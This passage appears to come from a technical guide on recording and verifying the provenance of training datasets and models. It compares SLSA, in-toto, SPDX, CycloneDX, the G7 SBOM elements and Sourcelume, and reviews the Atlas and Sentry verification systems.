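The developers also postponed full support for models that consist of a directory of files, because the provenance and signing tools computed different hashes for them. The example corpus is a directory of 1,000 files, so it would have the same problem.

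### What a dataset's record needs besides hashes

SLSA's format has no dedicated fields for the choices that shape a dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI recommended in 2025 that developers keep a document with five kinds of information. It calls this document a manifest, although it is much broader than a list of file hashes:

- the data sources, with exact version identifiers
- the origin of each source, such as a web address, a repository or a data broker
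- checksums and content hashes
- contents and usage statistics, such as the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes)
- the transformations that preprocessing applied to the raw data

All of these except the statistics have an obvious place in a SLSA record, and the team could attach the statistics as a byproduct. The Coalition wants the same information for validation and fine-tuning data, so that outsiders can audit it. It also asks developers to log the parameters and tools of every transformation, and to record mixture weights cryptographically so that nobody can change them unnoticed. It doesn't mention filter thresholds, classifier versions, random seeds or the people who label data. The first three would count as parameters or tools, but a team could follow the list and still leave them out.

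Mixture weights and filter thresholds can go in the settings file. Suppose an insider raises the share of forum posts in the corpus from 5% to 25%. Every source dataset still has the right hash, and the platform signs a genuine record of the run. Only the commit of the settings repository differs, so the verifier needs to know which commit the team approved to detect the change. An outsider who has the record but not the settings file can't determine the weights from the hash.

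Many teams judge the quality of a page with a classifier, which is a small trained model. A team can list the classifier's file among the dependencies like any other program, as in the deduplication record. However, an attacker who poisoned the classifier's own training data could teach it to let certain pages through, so the team would need provenance for the classifier too.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's "random" choices, and it belongs with the external parameters. SLSA also lets teams add fields elsewhere in the record, but general-purpose verifying software must ignore any field it doesn't recognize. An unrecognized external parameter should make the check fail, so the external parameters are the safer place for anything that affects the data.

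Human labelling fits least well, because no program produces the result. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the properties of labelled data depend on the version of the instructions, the group of people who did the work and the policy for settling disagreements. Labels are closer to SLSA's definition of a source, since people write them directly. If the team kept its labels in a repository at Source Level 2, the history would show which account entered each batch. SLSA accepts pseudonyms, so a labelling company wouldn't have to publish its workers' names.

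### Checking the whole chain with an in-toto layout

Someone still has to check that the right parties carried out every step in the right order. in-toto does this with a layout, a file that the project's owner writes and signs. The layout lists the steps, the public keys of those who may perform each one, and rules for how files pass between steps. The person or machine that performs a step signs an attestation called a link, which lists the hashes of the files that went in (materials) and came out (products).

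in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* covers a small program in three steps: copy the code, update the version number and package the result. At the end, the verifier unpacks the package and checks that the code inside is the file that came out of the version update. For the example corpus, the steps would be fetch, filter, deduplicate, mix and split. Two rules for the inputs of the mixing step would do most of the work:

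```
MATCH * WITH PRODUCTS FROM deduplicate
DISALLOW *
```

The first rule accepts every file whose name and hash match a file that the deduplication step reported as its output. The second rejects every other file, so the settings file would need its own rule above this one. in-toto recommends ending most rule lists with such a rule, because it otherwise allows any file that no rule forbids. Without the second rule, an intruder could add a file of poisoned text to the mixing step and the check would still pass.

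According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, the verifier first checks the layout's signature and expiry date, then collects the links and confirms that an authorised party signed each one and that no step is missing. It then compares materials with products, runs any final inspections and applies the remaining rules. Hashes, rather than clock times, establish the order of the steps. If the team had mixed the data before removing duplicates, the inputs of the mixing step would not match the outputs of deduplication.

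The same comparison catches a file swap between two steps only if the link contains the hash of the data the program read. The standard in-toto command-line tool hashes the inputs before starting the program, so malware of the kind used against SolarWinds could wait until a file had been hashed, then replace it before the mixing program opened it. The comparison would catch this swap if the mixing program hashed the data as it read it.

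According to in-toto, a link doesn't belong to a particular layout, so the team can filter the encyclopedia once and use the same link for several corpora. The layout's owner is responsible for the layout's quality. In-toto's specification gives the example of a layout that requires no code review. Similarly, a layout for the corpus could leave out the filtering step, and every check would still pass.

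### Which data steps a second party can repeat

Without further checks, users have to trust whoever signed the records. A second party can reduce the need for this trust by rerunning a step on the same inputs and comparing hashes. An in-toto layout can make this compulsory by requiring links from several parties for one step, and in-toto then checks that they all report the same materials and products.

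This check works only for deterministic steps, which always turn the same inputs into the same bytes. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using it for every deterministic part of an AI pipeline, including preprocessing. For model training, which isn't repeatable, they would rely on evidence about the process, such as statements signed by the hardware. However, not all preprocessing is deterministic.

| Step | Same bytes on a second run? | How to make it repeatable |
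|---|---|---|
| Fetching web pages | No, because pages change | Save a snapshot and start from there |
| Filtering by fixed rules | Yes, with the same software version | Record the hash of the program |
| Filtering with a classifier | Not always, because of rounding | Save the classifier's scores |
| Deduplication | Only if a fixed rule decides which copy to keep | Sort the documents first |
| Mixing by random sampling | Only with the same seed and input order | Record the seed and sort the documents |
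| Splitting into files | Yes, if the documents arrive in the same order | Fix the order |
| Human labelling | No | Treat the labels as an input |

Many of these problems come from running a job on multiple machines at once. If a deduplication program keeps whichever copy of a document it processes first, the result depends on which machine finishes first. The copies may differ slightly, or come from sources that the team weights differently.

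Rounding errors can change a classifier's scores. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Cesarano and Monperrus list this among the reasons two training runs differ, and note that drivers and other system software can also change a finished model's output. A page that scores just above the threshold on one machine can therefore score just below it on another.

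Even without any tampering, two runs could agree on 99.9999% of the documents and still produce different hashes for almost all of the 1,000 files. If rounding changed the decision on one in a million of the corpus's 500 million documents, the two versions would differ in 500 documents. Each file holds exactly half a million documents in sequence, so one missing document near the beginning moves a document across every later file boundary and changes the hash of every later file.

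If rounding differences make a classifier-based filter hard to reproduce exactly, the team can split the step in two. The classifier first scores every document, and the team stores the scores as an artifact. A separate program then applies the threshold to the stored scores, and anyone can repeat this second step exactly. To check the scores themselves, another party can recompute a sample and accept small differences. The team can also compare hashes of individual documents instead of whole files. If the filters only remove whole documents, any output document that was not in the input is a sign of tampering, regardless of rounding differences.

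SLSA warns that repeated runs give little protection if all parties use the same flawed software, because one attack can compromise all of them. Web data makes this easier for the attacker, who can put text that exploits a bug in the cleaning program on a public page. Every honest party that repeats the step will process that page and get the same corrupted result. Repetition also can't reveal poison that was already in the inputs. And the second party needs a copy of everything, including the purchased dataset, whose licence may forbid sharing. SLSA notes a similar obstacle for closed-source software, where the alternative is for one company to build several independent systems, probably at a prohibitive cost.

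### Do the formats allow only one parent?

Cesarano and Monperrus raise the more basic objection that SLSA and in-toto can't represent the ancestry of AI artifacts, because both frameworks model only deterministic steps with a single parent. A merged model, for example, descends from several models, and a dataset like the example corpus descends from several sources.

The record format contradicts the claim about parents, because it sets no limit on the number of input datasets. The deduplication record above lists three. SLSA's definition of a build allows multiple input artifacts, and in-toto's links can list multiple materials and products. Without this, they couldn't describe ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves count 4,664 direct dependencies in the 48 open-source projects they measured.

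The claim about determinism is also too strong. A provenance record describes one run and does not guarantee that another run would match it. SLSA does not require reproducible builds, and the format used in the CIFAR-10 trial has a reproducibility field that the documented example sets to "false". in-toto checks bit for bit that the output of one step matches the input of the next, but it compares two runs of the same step only if the layout requires several parties to perform that step.

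A narrower version of the objection is correct. The list of dependencies is unordered and has no standard way to record how much each one contributed, so a source that makes up 80% of a corpus looks the same as one that makes up 5%. Neither framework has a standard entry for decisions such as using a safety threshold to choose which version to release. Cesarano and Monperrus want the ancestry to include such decisions as separate items.

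They also point out that companies have no agreed rules on what each should attest, in how much detail and to whom. Licences, trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits discourage disclosure. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion pairs of images and captions, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list all of those models. Developers could have used SLSA's format to record the link between each model and the dataset, but this would have helped identify the models only if they had chosen to publish the records.

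## What does a bill of materials say about a dataset?

A bill of materials (BOM) describes a finished artifact for the people who receive it, including who made it and its licence. A provenance record describes one run of a program, so a lawyer or buyer who wants to know what is in the example corpus would start with the BOM rather than a chain of build records. However, neither of the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, requires an entry to contain the dataset's hash, and much of the information about how people collected and processed the data is free text that no program can check.

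### The SPDX Dataset profile

SPDX 3 consists of profiles, each a set of fields for one subject, such as licences, security or AI models. Only the Core profile is compulsory. The Dataset profile treats a dataset as a kind of software package, so a dataset has all the fields of a package, such as a name, a version and a download address. It also has 13 fields of its own, which version 3.0.1 defines as follows.

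| Kind of value | Fields |
|---|---|
| Free text | Collection process, preprocessing, anonymisation methods, noise, known biases, intended use, update mechanism |
| Choice from a fixed list | Type of data, availability, confidentiality level, presence of sensitive personal information |
| Number | Size in bytes |
| Name and value | Sensor that collected the data, with its calibration |

One choice for availability is "scrapingScript", which means that the provider doesn't distribute the data, so each user has to reassemble the dataset, typically with a script from the provider.

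Of the 13 fields, only the type of data is mandatory, and it can be set to "noAssertion". The profile also requires five ordinary package fields: the build time, the release time, the originator, the download address and the primary purpose. Like any other package, a dataset needs a name, an identifier and a record of who created the entry and when.

SPDX's *Dataset* page adds that every dataset needs exactly one "declared" and one "concluded" licence. The declared licence is the one found in the dataset itself, for example by an automated tool. The concluded licence is the one the BOM's author believes applies. A single licence statement can combine several licences, which would suit the encyclopedia dump and the purchased dataset. For millions of web pages with no stated licence, the team would probably have to enter "no assertion", which SPDX allows even if the BOM's author never tried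 to determine the licence.

SPDX makes the hash and the version optional for a dataset, although it requires a version for an AI model. The team could therefore publish a valid entry for the corpus with only a name, an address and two dates. A user who downloaded 1,000 files from that address could not tell whether they were the files the entry describes.

### Links to a model and to other datasets

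SPDX stores each link between artifacts as a separate entry called a relationship. It has a starting point, a type and one or more targets. Several types are useful for datasets:

- `trainedOn` and `testedOn` link a model to the datasets that its developers used for training and testing, as SPDX defines them.
- `descendantOf` links a dataset to the datasets from which it derives.
- `contains` links a dataset to its files.
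- `hasInput` and `hasOutput` link a build to what it read and wrote.

The team could use the last pair and SPDX's Build profile to describe its deduplication run much as it would in a SLSA record. If the team uses only the preprocessing field, the entry may contain only the word "deduplication".

In SPDX, each relationship in a BOM can be marked as complete, incomplete or "no assertion". This distinguishes a model trained on only the three datasets listed from one trained on at least those three. A BOM can also state that a model has no training datasets. A relationship has no field for the proportion that each dataset contributed, a gap that SLSA and in-toto also have.

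*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists the upcoming version's changes, including an updated Dataset profile and 76 relationship types, up from 59. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, says the changes to existing profiles add information on provenance and information relevant to rules such as the EU's AI Act. SPDX released the first candidate for testing in January 2026 and warned that some features might still change. Bennet announced plans for a second candidate, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release as of 12 October.

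### An entry for the example corpus

The entry below describes the finished corpus in SPDX 3.0.1. It uses invented names, shortens the hash, and omits the declared licence and the note on who created the entry.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "https://example.com/corpus/2026-03",
    "name": "Example corpus",
    "software_packageVersion": "2026-03",
    "originatedBy": "https://example.com/corpus-team",
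    "builtTime": "2026-03-03T18:00:00Z",
    "releaseTime": "2026-03-09T09:00:00Z",
    "software_downloadLocation": "https://example.com/corpus/2026-03/files",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "data",
    "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
    "dataset_datasetSize": 1000000000000,
    "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "yes",
    "dataset_dataCollectionProcess": "Web crawl, encyclopedia dump, purchased dataset",
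    "dataset_dataPreprocessing": [
      "Filtered for spam, broken pages and language",
      "Deduplicated",
      "Mixed by source weight",
      "Split into 1,000 files"
    ],
    "verifiedUsing": [
      {
        "type": "Hash",
        "algorithm": "sha256",
        "hashValue": "5b0e...",
        "comment": "Hash of the signed manifest"
      }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "https://example.com/corpus/2026-03",
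    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": [
      "https://example.com/crawl/2026-02",
      "https://example.com/encyclopedia/2026-02",
      "https://example.com/purchased/v4"
    ],
    "completeness": "complete"
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "https://example.com/corpus/2026-03",
    "relationshipType": "hasConcludedLicense",
    "to": ["NoAssertionLicense"]
  }
]
```

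Each of the three source datasets would need its own entry with its own hash. A model's developers would publish one more relationship, of type `trainedOn`, from their model to the corpus's identifier.

### How the working group chose the fields

An open group within SPDX began work on the AI and dataset profiles in 2021. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the group, describe the process in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom had attended more than six. It considered 103 possible fields, many of them from documents that researchers already publish alongside datasets and models. The group prioritized adoption over completeness, so it made a field mandatory only if most projects were likely to have the information.

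The result was 36 fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues list 20 for AI models and 18 for datasets, but they don't explain why those add up to 38. The 18 dataset fields are probably the profile's own 13 plus the five package fields that it makes mandatory. Counting the same way gives 20 for AI models. If that is how they counted, only 28 of the fields were new to SPDX, and the rest already existed for software.

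The project then tested the fields in four ways:

- The fields could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the EU's AI Act requires when someone registers a high-risk system.
- They covered all 46 requirements that the researchers extracted from eight studies of how organisations would use an AI BOM.
- They covered almost everything that ten practitioners asked for in interviews, except details of configuration and deployment.
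- At a large software company, they covered every item on the internal ethics and legal checklists. Automated tools could fill in 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

These tests show that SPDX has fields for the information people want, but not that people can fill them in correctly or that a recipient can check the entries. Members of the project also did much of the matching themselves. They acknowledge that SPDX matches the rules for medical devices partly because both rely on general free-text fields, which may make automation harder.

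In the interviews, practitioners asked for the "lineage" of data, which the researchers matched to four fields: the originator, the collection process, the update mechanism and the download address. These fields do not include the hash, so a team could fill in all four honestly for a corpus that an intruder had altered.

### How CycloneDX describes a dataset

In CycloneDX, a dataset is a component of the type "data", listed alongside software libraries and models. A model's entry can include a model card, a section on its task, design, performance and limitations. The card has a list of datasets, and each item in the list can refer to a data component by its label. For the example corpus and a model trained on it, the main lines would be:

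```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-model",
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "corpus-2026-03" } ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "corpus-2026-03",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Example corpus",
      "version": "2026-03",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b0e..." } ],
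      "data": [
        {
          "type": "dataset",
          "contents": { "url": "https://example.com/corpus/2026-03/files" }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

CycloneDX's official example for version 1.7, which describes a text-to-speech model and its training data, is less careful. The dataset's entry gives a publisher, a name, a web address and the classification "public", but no hash, licence or signature, although the format has fields for all three. The version is listed as "SNAPSHOT", which in Maven, a common Java build tool, marks a version still in development that may change from one day to the next. Two users who followed the address a month apart could not tell from this entry whether they had the same data.

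CycloneDX describes how an artifact was made more precisely than SPDX, which uses free text. According to Ecma International, its "formulation" section breaks the work into workflows, tasks and steps, and can hold both the declared process and a record of what happened. A team can put this section in a separate document with stricter access, so it could publish its list of sources while keeping the mixture weights secret.

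Two more sections would help with the purchased dataset. "Compositions" records how complete a list is. If the vendor refused to name its sources, the team could mark the list as incomplete and covering only the producer's own components. "Citations" records who supplied each piece of information, so the team could attribute the licence statement to the vendor. However, Ecma International notes that the standard defines no way to verify that a BOM is accurate or complete.

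### The G7's ten dataset elements

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats, and each leaves most choices to the author. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of the minimum information that a software BOM for AI should include. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, Britain and Japan issued it in collaboration with the European Commission. The list is voluntary and creates no legal requirements or technical standard. It doesn't prescribe a format, so a producer could follow it in SPDX or CycloneDX. Ten of its elements concern datasets.

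| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | The name that the creator gave the dataset |
| Description | Main use, such as training or evaluation, and whether the dataset is public |
| Content | Subject matter and file format |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique identifier |
| Hash | The hash of the dataset |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, and methods of collection, processing and labelling |
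| Statistical properties | Figures such as the mean, median and range |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data is personal, copyrighted, confidential or related to national security |
| Dependency relationship | Software used to create and maintain the dataset, and any dataset from which it largely derives |
| Licence | A link to the licence |

The list includes the hash that SPDX leaves optional, but it is less strict about datasets than about models. For a model, the G7 group asks for a version, a timestamp and the hash algorithm, preferably one that an authority such as the US standards agency has approved. It does not ask for these for a dataset, so a producer could follow the list exactly and still publish a hash without naming the algorithm needed to recompute it.

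The wording on parent datasets is also vague. If the encyclopedia supplies only a few percent of the example corpus, it is unclear whether the corpus "largely" derives from it. The team would do better to list every source.

The G7 group also asks for a digital signature, but from the author of the BOM, who may not have created the dataset. If a company trains a model on the example corpus and writes its own BOM, the signature shows that the company approved the description, but not that the team behind the corpus or the vendor of the purchased dataset approved anything.

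### Apache Sourcelume and the option not to disclose

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, is developing Apache Sourcelume, a system for recording the origin and licensing of training data. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) describe it in a November post, *Tiny model, full provenance*. Sourcelume consists of a metadata format, a registry that stores the records, and tools for producing them. The post cites a 2024 audit that found licence information missing in more than 70% of cases on popular dataset-hosting sites.

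Sourcelume has two types of record. A `ProvenanceRecord` describes a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence. A model's producer publishes a `TrainingProvenanceRecord` to describe the model's training data. The record identifies each dataset by the permanent identifier of that dataset's `ProvenanceRecord`, and gives the number of tokens and the share of the training data that the dataset contributed. If a producer listed the three sources of the example corpus separately, a reader could see how much of the training text came from the web crawl.

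The producer also has to describe the list as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest refusal to disclose is useful information. "Undisclosed" is clearer than SPDX's "no assertion", which for a licence can mean that the author tried and failed to determine the answer, never tried, or chose not to give it. A customer who sees "undisclosed" knows whom to ask and can decide not to use the model. But a producer can still leave out an embarrassing dataset and call the list "complete".

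The developers tried out the dataset record on DFM Mímir, a training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project. They worked through it dataset by dataset, using the tables in the corpus's own report. The test shows that the format can describe a real corpus with many sources, but it can't confirm that the tables were right, because the information came from the people who made the corpus. Sourcelume is meant to publish claims in a common format and at a fixed address so that other people can compare and challenge them, and it doesn't try to settle whether the claims are right.

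### The schemes compared

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is mainly meant to let training software load a dataset without custom code. It describes the dataset's files and the structure of the records inside them, and it can include a hash for each file. Rajbahadur and colleagues group it with formats that often describe AI components in isolation from the software around them, which is the gap that an AI BOM should fill. The team could use Croissant alongside SPDX by linking the corpus's SPDX entry to a Croissant file through the `hasMetadata` relationship.

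The table compares the other four schemes.

| | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 | G7 elements | Sourcelume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and identifier mandatory, version optional | Name, version and label | Name and identifier, no version | Permanent identifier |
| Hash | Optional | Optional | Included, without the algorithm | Outside its stated scope |
| Origin | Originator and address mandatory, collection process in free text | Publisher and address | Sources, creator and collection methods | Origin and chain of custody |
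| Processing steps | Free text, or a linked build | Formulation section | Part of provenance, plus a list of tools | Outside its stated scope |
| Parent datasets | `descendantOf` relationship | Pedigree section | Datasets from which it largely derives | For models, a list with shares |
| Licence | Two statements mandatory, but "no assertion" is valid | Optional | Link to the licence | Included |
| Signature | No field for one | Optional | On the BOM, by its author | Outside its stated scope |

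A missing signature field matters less than a missing hash, because the team can put an SPDX document inside an in-toto statement and sign that. The signature protects the description, but it indirectly protects the data only if the document contains the hash of the corpus.

### Which fields can a program check?

A program can check an entry's form without access to the data, so an entry can pass even if the dataset it describes doesn't exist. The program can confirm that the mandatory fields are present, that dates are in a valid format, and that fields limited to a fixed list of values contain one of them.

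With the 1,000 files at hand, a program can check much more. It can recompute the hash and the size in bytes and, for the G7's statistical properties, confirm that the average document is about two kilobytes. Only the hash helps against a deliberate attacker, who could easily keep the size and the average the same. The program should also check which hash algorithm the author used, because SPDX accepts some weak ones. Researchers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, and Adler-32 is a simple checksum for catching accidental errors.

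A program can partly check identifiers. It can follow the encyclopedia dump's identifier to the dump's entry and compare the hash there with the one in the filtering step's provenance record. If the hashes match, the team filtered the dump that the entry describes. This works only if somebody published the entry and included a hash.

No program can use the finished corpus to confirm the claims in the free text, such as how the team removed spam or whether it listed every bias it knew about. Some fields with fixed lists of answers have the same weakness, even though they look more precise. The answer "complete", for example, is only the team's claim. Software can sort datasets by a "no" to the question about sensitive personal information, but that answer is only as reliable as the team's search through 500 million documents. A scanner could disprove the "no" by finding a phone number, but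 no scanner can prove that the corpus contains nothing sensitive.

Comparing several sources can expose some false or careless statements. Bennet presents a tool that collects metadata from places such as source code, user guides and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and flags conflicts, for example over licences. The tool would flag a conflict if the vendor's website and the team's BOM gave different licences for the purchased dataset, but it would not detect an error that the team had copied from the vendor.

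The team can also replace some free text with references to evidence. For example, it can link the corpus to the signed provenance record for the deduplication run instead of just writing "deduplicated". A reader then has to trust the platform that signed the record rather than the team's description.

### What does "the hash of the dataset" mean?

The G7 group gives the hash "over the dataset file" as an example of a dataset hash. The example corpus has 1,000 files, so the team has to choose what to hash, and each choice gives a different value for the same data.

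If the team packed all the files into one archive and hashed that, a user who packed identical files could get a different hash, because archives usually store details such as file order and modification times. The user would also need the whole terabyte to check anything.

SPDX has its own method for packages with many files, called the package verification code. A program hashes every file, sorts the hashes, joins them into one string and hashes that string. Because the hashes are sorted, the order of the files doesn't matter, but the method also ignores the files' names and folders. If the example corpus had separate training and test folders and someone moved a file from the test folder to the training folder, the code would stay the same, even though a model trained on the altered corpus would have seen some of its test questions in advance. SPDX keeps the method for compatibility with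 older versions but discourages it wherever an identifier computed from the content can replace it.

A hash of the signed manifest avoids this problem because the manifest also covers the paths. It is the best choice for the example corpus if the team also publishes the manifest, so that users can check individual files. The BOM could also list each of the 1,000 files as a separate element with its own hash, but that would mostly repeat the manifest. A list of all 500 million documents would be far too large.

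The team has to state which method it chose. SPDX's hash entry has a field for the algorithm but none for its input, so the example entry describes the input in a comment. Without that comment, a user who hashed an archive would get a mismatch and could not tell whether someone had tampered with the corpus or the team had used another method.

A hash also applies to only one version of the data. Each time the team removes a document and signs a new manifest, it should publish an entry with a new identifier, version and hash, and link it to the old entry. The SPDX relationships `hasDeletedFile` and `hasAddedFile` can show that one file replaced another. The old entry should stay online because BOMs for earlier models still refer to it. Once the team has deleted the old file, nobody can recompute its hash, but the entry still shows which version a developer claims to have used.

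Some datasets are never finished. A company that trains on a continuous stream of search logs has no fixed set of bytes to hash. It can save a snapshot for each training run and give each snapshot its own entry, or it can publish an address and describe the updates in free text. The second option is valid in SPDX, but it doesn't identify the data behind a particular model. A dataset that each user reassembles with a scraping script has a similar problem, because two users may download different pages. The provider can hash the script, but a matching hash would show only that both users ran the same script.

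## How can a model be tied to the data it was trained on?

Suppose a company publishes a language model with a bill of materials that names the example corpus as the training data. The corpus and the model both have valid signatures, but neither signature shows that the company trained this model on this data. The company could have used last year's version of the corpus, or added pirated books or the questions from a test on which the model later does well. A SLSA record of the training run could list the corpus's hash, but if the company trains on its own machines, it would sign that record itself.

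An outsider needs evidence that the corpus was used in training and that no other data was. Ruling out extra data is harder, and it matters most if an attacker slipped in their own documents.

### Why training again doesn't settle it

A sceptic can check many programs by compiling the source code again and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this check fails for models. Developers can't normally reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so its hash gives no evidence about the procedure that produced it. The cause is rounding, which also makes classifier-based filters hard to repeat. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, add numbers in an order that depends on which threads finish first, and the order affects how the sum is rounded. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences build up.

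Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that bit-exact training of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) took 1.6% to 8.2% longer on eight GPUs. The largest models also need their individual layers split across several GPUs, and the deterministic settings available for this cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

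Even if training were repeatable, a sceptic would need the data, the code and a similar budget to repeat it. Published estimates for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, range from $60 million to $120 million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to collect the evidence during training.

### Atlas: provenance signed by the hardware

Even at SLSA's strictest build level, users must still trust the platform's administrators. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal from Intel's research division, aims to remove the need for that trust by running each stage of a pipeline in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it is running. The isolation is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the program's memory.

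If the company used Atlas to train on the example corpus, the process would go as follows.

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every artifact that enters the job, including the corpus, the training code and the settings.
2. The client asks a verification service whether each input matches its "golden value", the known good hash that its producer registered in a transparency log.
3. The client checks that the hardware, firmware and software of the TEE are the expected ones, and training starts. During the run, the client records changes to the weights (the model's parameters) and the settings.
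4. At the end, the client hashes the finished model and signs an attestation with a key generated in the TEE. The attestation covers the inputs, the output and the state of the system.
5. The client includes in this attestation the hash of each verified input's own attestation, then submits it to the log.

The last step links the attestations in a chain. The model's attestation contains the hash of the attestation for splitting the corpus into files, which contains the hash of the one for mixing, and so on back to the first stage that used Atlas. Nobody can replace an early attestation without breaking the links after it. SLSA records connect through matching artifact hashes, whereas each signature in Atlas also covers the earlier records.

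To check the model, a verifier first validates the signatures and compares the hashes with the golden values. It then uses the TEE's statements to confirm that the expected software ran. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. A bank might trace it to the crawl, while a research group might stop at the finished corpus.

The prototype runs on Kubeflow, an open-source system for machine learning pipelines, and uses Intel's TDX for the TEE. It writes its records in the C2PA format and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

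### What the Atlas trials showed

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They adapted BERT, a well-known language model, and two versions of BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, both built on models of about 2 billion parameters. The reranker's training data consisted of queries, each with a good and a bad match.

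Training took less than 8% longer in all the tests, mainly because generating the records took time. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan more extensive benchmarks. They give no run times or dataset sizes, and they base their security analysis on the system's design, without testing real attacks. The 8% figure is plausible, since an earlier system they cite ran Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs with less than 10% overhead.

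Neither job trained a model from scratch. A complete chain of attestations for a fine-tuned model covers the fine-tuning data, but if the original developers kept none, the chain provides no evidence about the much larger dataset used to train the base model.

Atlas treats the companies that run the machines, the sites that host the artifacts and the artifacts' producers as possible attackers. Users still have to trust several other parties:

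- the chip maker, because Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities
- the operator of the transparency log, who has to keep the golden values accurate
- the verifier, who has to apply the policy correctly
- whoever issues and protects the participants' keys

In the prototype, the verification software runs in the attestation client next to the pipeline because that was easier to implement. A real deployment would need to run it somewhere the pipeline's operator can't control.

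Atlas also excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. A company that owns its data centre has physical access to every machine there, so this exclusion matters when the company itself is the suspect.

For large models, the most serious gap is in attesting the GPU. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators was incomplete in 2025. The TEE's attestation could therefore cover the program that sent the example corpus to the GPUs, but not fully cover what the GPUs did with it. NVIDIA has added confidential computing to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which could close part of this gap. To train a sizeable model, the company would also need to coordinate many TEEs in one run, which is still future work.

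Laminator, an earlier system by Duddu and colleagues, uses the same kind of hardware to attest facts about a model. Developers normally write model cards themselves, and readers have to trust their claims. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, Laminator produces "property cards" that a regulator can verify, because a TEE attests them and binds them cryptographically to the model. They consider Laminator complementary to Atlas and suggest adding such cards to the chain. A regulator could then check a stated property of the model as well as its history.

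### Sentry: checking data on its way into the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the data in GPU memory just before training uses it, so an attacker has little chance to swap a file after the check. The method also works with newer systems that copy data from storage straight to the GPU, bypassing the main processor, where signing software normally does its hashing.

Training programs make this difficult because they shuffle the data. If the company shuffles the example corpus, each batch may contain web pages, encyclopedia articles and purchased documents in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole would come out differently every time. Sentry uses a lattice hash instead, which adds up the hashes of the individual items:

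H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod 2¹⁶

Here h(M₁) is the 64-byte hash of the first document, treated as a list of 32 two-byte numbers. The program adds the lists number by number and discards any overflow, so the order of the documents doesn't affect the total. Sentry keeps a separate running total for each source and, after the last batch, compares each total with the one the source's provider signed. To remove a document from the corpus, the team would subtract its hash and sign the new total, without rehashing the rest.

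Sentry can detect altered data only after the model has learned from it, because the totals aren't complete until the program has read the whole dataset. It also can't detect an attacker who poisons the model by reordering the data. The hash of an image covers only its pixels, so a changed label would apparently go unnoticed.

Gan and Ghodsi tested data loading with 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 40,000 text samples from HellaSwag, a language test. They used one workstation GPU and divided the data among 16 simulated providers. The table shows the share of data loading and preparation time spent on authentication, with batches of 32 items.

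| | Hashing on the main processor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 41% | 13% |
| Text | 76% | 5% |

The whole loading process ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text, partly because Sentry also moves other preparation work to the GPU. Going from one provider to 128 added 15% to the authentication time. The percentages don't include training, so the effect on a full run would probably be smaller.

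For models, Sentry's fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The largest gain came with GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. However, the comparison program hashed the model sequentially and needed up to 26 seconds for about 8.6 GB. Sigstore's 2023 tests, on different hardware, ran about 20 times as fast as this program, so Sentry's advantage over well-designed conventional software is probably much smaller.

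Storing a 64-byte hash with every document would add 32 GB to the example corpus, or about 3%. Sentry has been built only for NVIDIA GPUs, and it assumes that the person running it is honest. A company can use it to check that it is training on the genuine corpus, but outsiders get no proof that the company did so. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running it inside a GPU's secure area, and say it could speed up a framework like Atlas.

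### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem from the perspective of a regulator who doesn't trust the developer. It introduces the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model.

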